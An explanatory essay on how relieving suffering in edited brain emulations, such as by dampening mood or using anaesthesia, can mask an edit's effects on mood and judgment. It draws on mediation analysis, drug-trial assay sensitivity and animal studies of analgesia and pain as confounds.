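# Welfare mitigations and experimental validity in tests of edited brain emulations

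## Brain emulations, edits to them, and why relief can cost information

A brain emulation, or uploaded mind, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain after death, slice it very thinly and image the slices. Engineers then model its cells and connections and run the model on a computer, joined to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's description of the goal as a model whose internal causal structure is "essentially the same as the original brain."

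Causal structure separates an emulation from a good imitation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches outputs by whatever means work. An emulation has to produce the same outputs from the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. This difference matters for experiments because a change that would depress the diarist should also depress a faithful emulation, and by the same mechanism, whereas altering the diary model teaches us nothing about the diarist's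 brain.

### How far the work has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, so any claim about how an edited human emulation would fare rests on argument or on analogy with animals and people.

Brain emulation has progressed furthest in small animals. Complete wiring diagrams exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly. Models of the worm in a simulated body reproduce some of its basic behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fly have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its some 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025. A whole human brain has about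 86 billion neurons. Recording neurons' activity lags behind mapping them. At that time, no team had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, optimistically estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons "could arrive within the decade." The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human brain simulation is "likely a few decades away." These dates are uncertain, partly because AI could automate much of the research and bring human emulation sooner than present rates suggest, as Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*.

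Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole populations of neurons respond and play a large part in mood. For anyone interested in mood, this gap matters more than the neuron counts, because a model with perfect wiring but no neuromodulators could be a poor guide to how the original would feel.

People want emulations for purposes ranging from basic neuroscience to the quick testing of psychiatric treatments. Some hope they would help make AI safe, because a machine with a human architecture would be easier to align with human values or because, as the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes it, emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. But Bradley and Saad argue that aligning an emulation could easily wrong it, since the process would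 include confinement, surveillance and changes to its goals.

### Edits and failed variants

Here, an edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's structure or parameters that is meant to improve its abilities. An editor might raise the density of some receptor, a protein through which a neuron responds to a chemical messenger, so that the same amount of the messenger has a stronger effect. The editor might also add neurons to a region or alter a learning rate, which is how much a connection's strength changes with each experience. All of this is easy in software. Sandberg, in another passage Chomanski quotes, observes that anybody with access to the system could change the data that make up an emulation's mental states.

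Predicting the result is much harder. Emulation is attractive because its engineers can copy a mind without understanding it as a whole, as long as they understand the component parts and how they interact. Sandberg calls this assumption "nonorganicism", and Mandelbaum (2022) examines it at length in *Everything and More*. But to know in advance whether ten percent more of a receptor will sharpen attention without also raising anxiety, an editor needs a theory of the whole brain, which copying does not require. No such theory is in sight. Zanichelli and colleagues count inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems, even for small brains.

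So editors would have to work partly by trial and error. They would make copies, edit each one differently, run them and observe the results. An edited copy is a variant. Some variants would think better than the original, but others, perhaps most, would be confused, agitated or apathetic. A variant harmed by its edit is a failed variant.

The closest published description of this is a thought experiment by Bradley and Saad. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company adjusts her wiring and parameters by trial and error until she is coherent. Before then, she spends a very long time in a state like dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has fragmentary emotions and conscious thoughts. Editors who start from a sound copy and change one thing would have an easier job than Emma's makers, who are trying to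 get an emulation to work at all. The editors would presumably harm fewer emulations, but they would still harm some.

Sandberg had already warned, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that flawed early scans could leave "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of." In a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had compared the first conscious machines to human infants whom scientists engineer to have cognitive and emotional deficits so they can study how the infants develop. He argues that no ethics committee should approve such work, and that the machines would have nobody on the committee to represent them. Metzinger was writing about machines that turn out defective because their makers know too little, whereas researchers searching for edits expect to create defective minds and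 do so anyway to find the good ones.

### Whether there is anyone to relieve

All of this assumes that an emulation can feel, which is disputed. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which, until the question is settled, people should treat an emulation as they ought to treat the corresponding biological creature. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg applies the same caution to emulated people. The Sandberg principle is a presumption made because we don't know whether emulations can suffer, and Sandberg expects neither agreement on whether software can suffer nor an easy way to prove it. Good evidence that a particular emulation felt nothing would remove the reason for applying the presumption to it. Human emulations might supply some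 of that evidence, because researchers could ask them whether they were in pain.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad told the Harvard Political Review that simulated animals could never think or feel. Mandelbaum's doubts are more specific and concern conscious experience. A belief seems to be any state that plays a certain role in a mind: perception causes it, it enters into inferences, and it combines with desires to produce action. Software could presumably have states that play this role. It is much less obvious that the experience of seeing green consists in playing a role. If consciousness depends on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical form, a copy of the wiring could talk and plan like the original but feel nothing. A variant that behaved as if depressed would then not feel depressed, and there would be no welfare reason to relieve it.

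That possibility does not excuse an experimenter from taking precautions, because the experimenter will not know which kind of variant is running. In most settings, following Sandberg's caution wastes only a little effort if the emulation turns out to be insentient. In a test, the precautions may also spoil the result, whether or not the emulation was suffering.

### Direct and contingent suffering

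Animal researchers have long faced a version of this problem. Their standard vocabulary for it comes from *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (Russell and Burch, 1959), which defines three Rs. Replacement means using insentient material instead of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount and precision of information. Refinement means making inhumane procedures rarer or less severe for the animals still used.

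Under Sandberg's principle, an emulated mouse is not a perfect replacement for a live one, since the software may be sentient. Louis-Maerten, Rodriguez Perez and colleagues, in *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles*, find a weaker sort of replacement in Russell and Burch, which covers a sentient subject that anaesthesia has made temporarily insentient. An emulation under anaesthesia might qualify. For variants that are awake, the remaining options are to run fewer of them and to make each run less unpleasant.

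How much can be done about an experiment's unpleasantness depends on its source. Russell and Burch called distress "inhumanity", without meaning to reproach the experimenter, and divided it into two kinds. Direct suffering is an unavoidable consequence of the procedure, even when the experimenter carries it out perfectly. Contingent suffering is an incidental by-product that the experiment could do without. In their example, guinea pigs are injected with material suspected of carrying tuberculosis. If some develop the disease, their suffering is direct, because the test looks for that disease. If other germs or toxins in the injection make them ill, their suffering is contingent, and it also makes the result harder to interpret. Russell and Burch also noticed an awkward middle case, a test for fever-causing contaminants. The test may raise an animal's temperature only slightly, but technicians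 often restrain the animal for over an hour to perform it. The restraint contributes nothing to the result, yet the test is hard to do without it.

An emulated variant could suffer in all these ways. It might be lonely, bored by a bare virtual room, or uncomfortable in a crudely simulated body, all for reasons unrelated to its edit. Long batteries of tests would be its equivalent of restraint. Relieving this kind of suffering mostly improves the science too. If a lonely variant is miserable, the cause could be its loneliness or its edit, and giving it company removes the first possibility. Russell and Burch made the general claim that inhumane treatment makes experimental results ambiguous. This is convincing for contingent suffering, but much less so when the suffering is what the experimenter has to observe.

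### An edit that enlarges working memory and lowers mood

In a hypothetical experiment, editors raise the density of one receptor in the frontal cortex of an emulated adult to try to enlarge working memory, which holds things like a telephone number or the steps of an argument while a person uses them. The edit works, and the variant can hold ten digits, compared with seven for the unedited copy. But over the following weeks of simulated time, the variant's mood sinks. It rates its days at three on a ten-point scale, while the unedited copy rates its days at six. The variant also turns down a risky but promising project that the unedited copy accepts.

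The low mood is a harm, and if the variant can feel, its makers have a strong reason to relieve it. It is also a finding, quite possibly the most important one of the test, since nobody should adopt the edit without knowing about it. The harm and the finding are the same mood, so the researchers cannot remove the harm and keep the finding. Suppose they hold the variant's mood at six from the first day. The variant does not suffer, but the relief masks the edit's effect on mood. Their records show three extra digits and no drop in mood, so they approve the edit. The next copy to receive it gets no such support and unexpectedly becomes depressed.

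The loss of information about the rejected project is subtler. The edit may have changed the variant's judgment directly, or it may have changed only the variant's mood, which then made the project look hopeless. Relief that lifts the mood would leave a direct effect on judgment in place but remove one mediated by mood, along with any sign that the edit could make the variant timid.

If the gain in memory for digits does not depend on mood, it will show up just as well in a contented variant. A team that wanted to know only whether memory had grown could then relieve the low mood from the start without losing information, so the low mood is contingent suffering for that team. The same low mood is direct suffering for a team that has to decide whether the edit is fit for use. Whether suffering is direct or contingent, in Russell and Burch's terms, therefore depends on the question the experiment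 is meant to answer.

Rules on animal research often allow experimenters to withhold pain relief where giving it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. If they don't withhold relief, the makers of a variant have three main mitigations to consider. Dampening weakens affect while the variant stays awake and active, as the virtual painkillers that Sandberg suggests would do for pain. In the example, it would push the three back up towards six. Anaesthesia, or running only the parts of the brain model that a task needs, is meant to ensure that nobody is there to suffer, but it also leaves researchers with no mood to measure. Ending the run early limits how long the suffering can last, but a run that stops after four days will miss a mood that takes weeks to sink.

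## What a test of an edit has to detect

An edit that improves memory may also change a variant's mood, values and judgment. The memory gain is easy to check by testing whether the variant can repeat ten digits. The other changes are harder to detect, partly because each can be mistaken for another.

### Mood, values and judgment as outcomes

Mood is the part of affect that lasts for hours or weeks and need not be about anything in particular. Values are what a mind cares about and how much, such as how much of its own time it would give up to spare a stranger some pain. Judgment is skill in reaching sound beliefs and decisions from evidence and values. When a variant turns down a promising project, any of these may have changed. It may feel too flat to start, it may no longer care whether the project succeeds, or it may put the odds of success at 30 percent when they are 60.

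Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the variant to estimate the odds of success before asking for its decision. If its estimates match how often such projects succeed, its judgment of the odds is intact and something else caused the refusal. Offering it trades, such as an hour of dull work for a benefit to someone else, would show whether its values had changed, and daily ratings would track its mood.

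In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose testing emulations with the instruments psychologists use on people, which score self-reports, behaviour and reaction times. They note that people taking these tests may fake, exaggerate or answer carelessly, and that a well-made test includes checks for inconsistency. A variant that knew a low rating would bring relief or end its run could have a stronger motive than most people to distort its answers. Choices are harder to fake, but a single choice usually reflects mood, values and judgment together.

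An emulation also provides a complete record of what every simulated neuron did, which no human trial has. But Linssen and Koene point out that nobody can yet, in general, tell what such activity represents. Researchers would have to learn which patterns go with low mood by matching them to what emulations report, so errors in the reports would carry over into how researchers interpret the record.

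*Validating indicators of subjective animal welfare* distinguishes indicators that cause a subjective state, such as adequate food, from indicators that result from it, and argues that the two need different kinds of validation. In an emulation, the simulated dopamine level would be among the causes of mood, and a mood rating would be an effect. Relief can make either indicator misleading. If dampening acts downstream of the dopamine signal, the variant may feel better while its dopamine record still looks depressed. A mitigation that only stopped the variant from complaining would improve its ratings but leave it just as miserable. A team that gives relief therefore needs both kinds of indicator. Even then, researchers can only infer a private experience, not measure it, as Mason (2026) says of animals in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*.

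### Construct, internal and external validity

Russell and Burch's three Rs help a reviewer decide whether an experiment's harms are necessary, but they are less useful for deciding whether the experiment can answer its question. The animal welfare scientist Hanno Würbel proposed a companion set of three Vs for that purpose, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) adopted them in *Animal Experimentation in Research* (2019).

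Construct validity is how accurately an experiment measures what it claims to measure. A mood rating has it only if "three out of ten" means the same to the variant as it did before the edit. An edit that made someone judge everything more harshly could lower the ratings without changing their mood. Construct validity also depends on the choice of subject, which should resemble the eventual target in the relevant biology.

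An experiment has internal validity if the researchers can attribute a change in the outcome to the treatment. This usually requires a control group, random assignment and assessors who do not know which subjects received the treatment. Tests on emulations should have high internal validity, since an unedited copy is a nearly ideal control. Linssen and Koene expect that uploading may itself change a person's personality, needs and goals, which would confound any comparison with the biological original. Comparing an edited copy with an unedited one avoids this problem, because both have been uploaded.

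Relief can undo this advantage if it goes to whichever subjects look distressed. Edited variants will look distressed more often and so get more relief. The test will then compare edited subjects who got a lot of relief with unedited subjects who got a little.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment. The DFG recommends deliberately varying those conditions, for example by using several strains of mice or several kinds of housing. If a variant spends its whole test in a quiet virtual room with its mood artificially supported, the test shows only how the edit behaves under those conditions.

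The DFG holds that welfare and validity support each other in most cases, and Eggel and Würbel (2020), in *Internal consistency and compatibility of the 3Rs and 3Vs principles*, find only a few conflicts between the two sets of principles. They argue that either a suitable study design or ethical deliberation can resolve these. A better design may recover the information, while deliberation is how researchers decide whether to do without it. Edits that act on mood are likely to be among the few conflicts, because the harm they cause is also the effect the test has to detect.

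### Whether the test could have found a harm

A test that finds no harm is reassuring only if it would have detected harm had there been any. The corresponding property in drug trials is assay sensitivity. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines it as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

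The effect of an insensitive drug trial depends on what the company hopes to show. An insensitive trial makes a good drug look useless when the aim is to prove that it beats a placebo, so the company has a strong reason to make the trial more sensitive. But if the company wants to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one, an insensitive trial can pass a drug that does nothing. A safety test of an edit is like this second kind of trial, because the editors hope to find that variants do no worse than unedited copies. Anything that shrinks the difference between the groups therefore favors the result the editors want.

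The FDA lists other treatment that "reduces the extent of the potential response" among the things that can shrink a measured effect. Relieving low mood is a treatment of this kind. Effects on mood are hard to detect even without such relief. The FDA names depression and anxiety among the conditions in which drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials.

The FDA suggests checking whether a trial can detect a benefit by giving one group the new drug, another a placebo and a third a drug already known to work. If the known drug does no better than the placebo, the trial could not have detected a benefit from the new one either. In a test of an edit, researchers would give the third group a change already known to lower mood and impair judgment, along with the same relief as everyone else. If the test missed this known harm, its failure to find harm from the new edit would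 be weak evidence that the edit is harmless. The researchers would be harming some emulations on purpose, although the relief, if it works, would limit their suffering.

### From edit to affect to judgment

An edit's two possible routes to judgment, direct and by way of affect, make a simple diagram:

edit → judgment

edit → affect → judgment

The second route is plausible for a memory edit. Linssen and Koene describe a common variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have associated this variant with better working memory. Dopamine also plays a part in mood, so an edit that adjusts it to improve memory may well change mood too.

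Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with such diagrams. The total effect of an edit is the difference between edited and unedited subjects when everything downstream is free to follow. The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the experimenter holds the intermediate variable, here affect, at the same chosen level in both groups. If *Y* is the judgment score and *m* the chosen level of mood, then

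controlled direct effect at *m* = *Y*(edited, mood *m*) − *Y*(unedited, mood *m*).

A trial that fixes everyone's mood measures only the controlled direct effect, which excludes any effect the edit has through mood. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the controlled direct effect does not provide a way to define the indirect effect.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the mediated part another way. The indirect effect is the change in judgment when the subject stays unedited but has the mood it would have had with the edit. The natural direct effect is the change in judgment when the subject gets the edit but keeps the mood it would have had without it.

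Pearl's illustration is a drug that gives people headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may in turn strengthen or weaken the drug. To learn how the drug would perform if chemists removed this side effect, the manufacturer needs to switch off only the path from drug to headache. Setting everyone's headache to zero would also remove headaches that have other causes. Researchers have the same choice when they give a variant relief. They could clamp its mood at six, so that neither good news nor bad could move it, or they could cancel only the drop that the edit causes and let ordinary ups and downs continue. The second is much closer to life with a repaired edit. If the makers intend to ship the edit with a permanent mood correction, the right test is one with that correction in place.

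If researchers leave mood alone, record it and adjust for it afterwards, their answers can be biased, as Robins and Greenland (1992) showed for this common method in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. For instance, poor simulated sleep might lower both mood and judgment, and researchers who adjusted for mood would then attribute to it an effect of sleep. Robins and Greenland also showed that randomizing the exposure alone does not separate its direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable such as mood without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each subject has a turn with and without the treatment. Pearl shows that researchers can measure the controlled direct effect, which is the exposure's effect with the intermediate variable held fixed, by experiment if they randomize that variable too. Researchers can't assign moods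 to people with much precision, but they might be able to do so with an emulation.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. One group of emulated people receives a milder edit than the one that lowered a variant's mood by three points, and a second group stays unedited. Both groups take a test of judgment on which higher scores are better. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores ordinarily vary from person to person.

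The edit's direct effect on judgment is slightly good, at +0.05. It also lowers mood by 0.6, and each unit of mood moves judgment by 0.5. The total effect is therefore

0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25,

enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 40th. This is a harmful edit.

Now the researchers dampen affect in both groups to 20 percent of its usual strength. The drop in mood shrinks to 0.12 and the harm it does to judgment shrinks to 0.06, which leaves a total of −0.01. The total becomes positive once less than a sixth of affect's usual strength remains. If the researchers hold affect completely fixed, the total is +0.05, and the harmful edit looks like a small improvement.

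A small effect also takes more subjects to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction, each group needs about 15.7 / *d*² subjects.

| Affect remaining | Measured effect on judgment | Subjects needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.25 | about 250 |
| 50% | −0.10 | about 1,570 |
| 20% | −0.01 | about 157,000 |
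| None (held fixed) | +0.05 | about 6,300 |

With 250 subjects in each group and no relief, the team would detect the harm four times in five. With affect at 20 percent, it would find a significant difference about one time in twenty, the same rate as if the edit did nothing.

The figures depend on the assumptions. Dampening would narrow the normal spread of moods and therefore of scores, reducing the 157,000 to roughly 119,000. Using copies of one person would remove most of the differences between subjects and could cut every figure in the table. But at any given level of noise, the required number of subjects grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 25 times smaller needs 625 times as many subjects.

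Adding subjects to compensate for relief could also defeat the purpose of relief. If dampening cuts each subject's suffering to a fifth, and suffering simply adds up across subjects, then 157,000 dampened subjects suffer as much as 31,400 undampened ones, and the undampened test needed only 250. The larger test would also measure the wrong effect very precisely. It would find a loss of 0.01 under relief, when the people who adopt the edit will lose 0.25. The team could calculate the second figure from the first only if it knew how the effect changes with the strength of relief. Keeping the group at 250 is no better. The DFG warns that samples too small to show anything can be ethically worse than samples that are too large, because the animals have then suffered for a worthless result.

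How strongly mood affects judgment matters as much as the dose of relief. If each unit of mood moved judgment by 0.05 instead of 0.5, the total effect would be +0.02 and relief would hide very little. Studies of people who take mood-altering drugs give some idea of the real figure, but nobody can measure it in an edited emulation yet.

### Masking and interaction

In this calculation, relief hides an effect of the edit. Relief can also create an effect by interacting with the edit. For example, an edit that raises the density of a receptor and a virtual sedative that acts on the same receptor might each be harmless alone but together leave the variant confused. Such an interaction could lead the team to reject a good edit, whereas masking leads it to approve a harmful one.

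Researchers can see the difference by comparing all four combinations. The scores here are again invented. In the masking column, the relief holds affect fixed.

| | Masking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, no relief | 0 | 0 |
| Relief only | 0 | 0 |
| Edit only | −0.25 | 0 |
| Edit and relief | +0.05 | −0.40 |

A team that gives relief to every emulation sees only the rows with relief. It wrongly concludes that the first edit is mildly helpful and the second seriously harmful. To correct these conclusions, it would need the "edit only" row, which requires running edited variants without relief.

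The usual statistical check for interaction takes the score with both factors, subtracts the scores with each factor alone, and adds back the score with neither. The result is +0.30 in the masking column and −0.40 in the other. Both differ from zero, so a statistician would report an interaction in each case, but only the separate scores show whether relief has removed a real effect or produced a spurious one.

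Edits can interact with mood as well as with relief. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, divide a total effect into four parts. Applied to an edit that may cause low mood, these are

- the controlled direct effect, which the edit has when low mood is absent;
- the pure indirect effect, in which the edit causes low mood, and low mood would do the damage even in an unedited brain;
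- the reference interaction, in which the edit worsens the effect of a low mood that was there anyway;
- the mediated interaction, in which the edit causes low mood and also has to be present for low mood to do damage.

Their medical example of a mediated interaction is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues.

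If there is a mediated interaction, a team cannot establish that relieving low mood is safe by lowering an unedited copy's mood for a day and checking its judgment. The copy's judgment might hold up even if the edit has made the variants' judgment fragile in a way that only shows when mood is low. The team might then wrongly conclude that mood has no bearing on judgment and relieve every variant. Interaction also makes the controlled direct effect depend on where the experimenter sets the mood, so the edit could look harmless at six and damaging at three. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect then no longer gives a result with a meaningful causal interpretation, so the team cannot recover the mediated effect this way.

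### When relief is safe for the data

The general rule from the diagram and the four-way comparison is that relief does not compromise the data if it acts on nothing between the edit and the outcome and does not alter the edit's effect. Relieving low mood therefore does not compromise the data in a test of memory for digits, if that memory does not depend on mood. It does in a test of judgment if judgment depends on mood, and it always does when mood is the outcome.

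Relief may change the scores without invalidating the test. If a virtual painkiller slows reactions by 20 milliseconds in both edited and unedited emulations, the difference between the groups stays the same. But both groups have to receive the painkiller, including the one that doesn't need it.

To apply the rule, a team has to know which paths run from the edit to the outcome. It might know them for a familiar edit, but a test of a new edit is largely meant to find them. The rule therefore helps least in the first runs of a new edit.

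*Experimental confounds*, by the British animal welfare charity RSPCA, describes a debate in arthritis research over whether animals with painful joints can have painkillers, which might interfere with the inflammation under study. A painkiller that reduces inflammation breaks the rule. But the RSPCA points out that uncontrolled pain, and the loss of natural behaviour that comes with it, are also confounds and could distort the data more than the drug would. So even when a painkiller breaks the rule, researchers have to compare the distortion from treating the pain with the distortion from leaving it untreated before they withhold relief.

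Comfortable surroundings are a harder case because they can change an edit's effect even when they relieve only contingent suffering. Suppose a team gives every subject company, a pleasant simulated house and a light workload. This relieves loneliness and boredom, which the edit did not cause, so it seems to leave the path from edit to mood unaffected. But some edits might leave mood untouched in easy conditions and make it collapse under strain. Such an edit would pass the test because the subjects were never under strain, and the first person to adopt it might break down after losing a job.

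The team can find this out without keeping its variants lonely for weeks. It can leave the comforts in place and add brief strains, such as an unfair review of the variant's work, then record how far mood falls and how long it takes to recover. These strains cause direct suffering in Russell and Burch's sense, but the team decides how severe they are and when they stop.

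## How pain and pain relief change results in animal experiments

Researchers who operate on laboratory animals have long had to weigh how much painkillers distort their results against how much untreated pain does, and a few have measured these effects. Their experiments are the closest thing to data on how pain relief would affect a test of an edited emulation. Most of the animals are mice and rats, and most of the drugs are opioids or anti-inflammatories. Opioids, such as morphine, fentanyl and buprenorphine, act on receptors that damp pain signals in the brain and spinal cord. Anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen, carprofen and meloxicam, stop the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals that inflame injured tissue and make its nerve endings more sensitive.

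### Side effects of painkillers

Neither family of painkillers acts only on pain. Opioid receptors also occur in the gut, on immune cells and in the part of the brainstem that controls breathing. Opioids therefore slow the gut and can cause nausea, so an animal given them may eat less and lose weight. This weight loss can mislead researchers who use weight to track a disease. Morphine and fentanyl also suppress the immune system, while buprenorphine does so much less.

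Prostaglandins take part in the first stage of bone healing, so a drug that blocks them may delay the repair of a fracture, although the evidence is inconclusive. Blocking them also changes any disease that involves inflammation. *Refinement of the motorised laminectomy-assisted rat spinal cord injury model* (Sreelatha, Palekkodan and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on mice with strokes in which meloxicam significantly reduced the area of dead brain tissue and buprenorphine did not. A new stroke treatment tested on mice given meloxicam would therefore have less damage to prevent.

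*Pain in Laboratory Animals* (Carbone 2011) describes a scientist's worry that pain relief could distort her results. She gives mice heart attacks by opening the chest and tying off a coronary artery, then tests whether a muscle growth factor helps the heart recover. If the growth factor fails in mice that are also on an anti-inflammatory drug, she can't tell whether it is ineffective or the drug interfered with it.

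### Side effects of untreated pain

Withholding the painkiller also confounds the experiment. A mouse with a chest wound may breathe less deeply because breathing hurts. It may also eat and drink less, so the researcher would be testing the growth factor in an underfed animal. Human heart attacks don't begin with chest surgery, so these effects aren't part of the disease she wants to model.

Pain also acts through hormones. Pain signals reaching the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, cause sympathetic nerves and the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and noradrenaline, which alter heart rate and blood pressure. They also cause the adrenal glands to release corticosterone, the rodent counterpart of cortisol, which changes how the body uses sugar and weakens immunity. These hormones inhibit natural killer cells, white blood cells that destroy tumour cells and infected cells. Animals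 in pain also sleep badly, move less and pay less attention, which matters in any experiment on learning or behaviour.

An animal whose pain is untreated differs from a healthy one in its hormones, immune cells, diet and sleep, as well as in the condition under study. Finding out how much these differences alter a result requires at least comparing treated and untreated animals.

### Tumour spread in rats after surgery

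The best evidence that pain can distort a result comes from rats injected with tumour cells. In *Morphine attenuates surgery-induced enhancement of metastatic colonization in rats*, Page, Ben-Eliyahu and colleagues used a breast cancer from the same inbred strain as their rats, so the animals' immune systems would not reject it. When such cells are injected into a vein, some lodge in the lungs and grow. Surgery increases the number that do, and morphine reduced this increase.

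Page, Blakely and Ben-Eliyahu (2001) then tested whether pain was responsible, in *Evidence that postoperative pain is a mediator of the tumor-promoting effects*. They opened the abdomens of anaesthetised rats and gave some of them pain relief, either fentanyl or an injection of morphine and a local anaesthetic around the spinal cord. Either treatment reduced the number of tumour cells that stayed in the lungs. The drugs made no difference in rats that were only anaesthetised, or that had neither anaesthesia nor surgery.

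The rats without wounds make the experiment persuasive. If the drugs had worked by attacking the tumour or stimulating the immune system, they should have helped those rats too, but they helped only the rats in pain. Some doubt remains because surgery promotes tumour spread in several ways. Benish and Ben-Eliyahu (2010), in *Surgery as a Double-Edged Sword*, describe how the stress hormones and prostaglandins released by surgery act directly on cancer cells and also weaken the immune response to them. An opioid might reduce some of this reaction even if the feeling of pain played no part in it. Results with an anti-inflammatory drug would be even harder to interpret, since it blocks prostaglandins whether or not the animal is in pain.

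Later work confirms that surgery has an effect separate from that of the anaesthetic. In an experiment reported in *Exercise boost after surgery improves survival in model of metastatic breast cancer* (2025), every mouse received tumour cells and an anaesthetic, but only some had an operation. Two weeks later, the operated mice had significantly more lung tumours, unless they had been kept with a running wheel since the operation. The wheel may have eased their distress or helped in some other way, but it can't have had a drug's side effects.

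There is weaker evidence of the same kind in people. *Negative oncologic impact of poor postoperative pain control in left-sided pancreatic cancer* (2017) links good pain control soon after surgery to longer survival, regardless of tumour biology or the type of operation. But the study used existing patient records rather than assigning patients to good or bad pain control, and those in the most pain may have been worse off in ways the records did not capture.

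### Which group is the distorted one

When treated and untreated animals give different results, scientists tend to blame the drug. Carbone and Austin (2016), in *Pain and Laboratory Animals*, object that this "may often be wrong, or unknowable", and the rats with tumours are their example. A little algebra shows why. Let *Y* be the result an animal would give with neither pain nor drug, *p* the amount by which untreated pain shifts it, *s* the shift from the drug's side effects, and *f* the fraction of pain's effect that the drug removes. Then

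untreated result = *Y* + *p*

treated result = *Y* + (1 − *f*)*p* + *s*

treated − untreated = *s* − *f p*.

Comparing rats that did and didn't get a painkiller after surgery can't by itself show whether the pain or the drug changed the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untreated rats average 150 lung tumours and treated rats 100. Pain may have raised the untreated rats' average from 100 to 150. Or pain may have had no effect, and the drug may have lowered the treated rats' average from 150 to 100 by some means other than relieving pain. The data are the same in both cases, but the untreated group is distorted in the first and the treated group in the second.

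Finding no difference between treated and untreated animals doesn't show that either group's result is correct. If the average would be 100 tumours without pain or the drug, pain adds 50, and a drug that abolishes the pain adds 50 through its effect on immune cells, then both groups average 150, which is 50 too many. To measure *s* separately, researchers have to give the drug to animals that are not in pain, as Page, Blakely and Ben-Eliyahu did. They also have to assume that the drug acts the same way in a healthy animal as in an injured one.

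Even if researchers know all these quantities, *Y* may not be what they want to know. People who have cancer surgery normally get painkillers, so a rat on painkillers may be the better model of a patient, side effects included. Hawkins, Armstrong and colleagues (2015), in *Applying refinement to the use of mice and rats*, make a similar argument about rheumatoid arthritis. Human trials rarely exclude painkillers, so the drugs can distort their results in the same way. For stroke and brain injury, Larson, Wilcox and Fairbanks (2019), in *Defining and managing pain in stroke and traumatic brain injury research*, distinguish studying how neurons die from testing treatments for patients. Anaesthetics and painkillers play no part in the onset of a stroke, but they are part of the care that follows in both people and animals. Researchers therefore have more reason to avoid these drugs in the first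 kind of study.

### Sepsis, where a painkiller can change who survives

The strongest evidence against using painkillers comes from studies of sepsis, the organ failure that can follow when the body's response to an infection gets out of control. To cause sepsis in mice, researchers tie off and puncture the caecum, a pouch at the start of the large intestine, so that bacteria leak into the abdomen. In *Buprenorphine Markedly Elevates a Panel of Surrogate Markers in a Murine Model*, Chen, Brenner and colleagues (2019) did this to 20 male mice in four groups of five. One group received none of the painkiller buprenorphine, and the others received one, two or three doses, 12 hours apart. After 28 hours, the team measured 62 immune signalling proteins in the blood.

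A single dose had no obvious effect. After two doses, levels of four proteins that predict death from sepsis were markedly higher in one of the five mice, and after three doses they were higher in three of the five. These are very small numbers. If ten mice, three of them with high readings, were split at random into two groups of five, all three would land in the same group one time in six.

An earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, makes the result more believable. In male mice, a dose of buprenorphine before surgery and another 12 hours later raised one of the four proteins 13-fold and cut survival from 70 percent to 10 percent, but the drug had no clear effect in female mice. In a third experiment that Chen and colleagues list, by Herndon and colleagues, a slow-release form of buprenorphine improved the mice's condition after surgery without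 changing survival or the immune proteins.

The cause is uncertain. Morphine can weaken the gut wall and let more bacteria through, and Chen and colleagues suggest that buprenorphine might do the same. If so, the drug worsens the infection, and a treatment that works against ordinary sepsis could fail against the more severe form. They recommend numbing the wound with a local anaesthetic, which all their mice had received, and leaving out repeated doses of buprenorphine in studies of later-stage sepsis. Some laboratories now avoid repeated doses. The mice in *Repurposing a detrimental antibody epitope as targeted therapeutics* (2026) received buprenorphine once, before surgery, because repeated doses might make them sicker.

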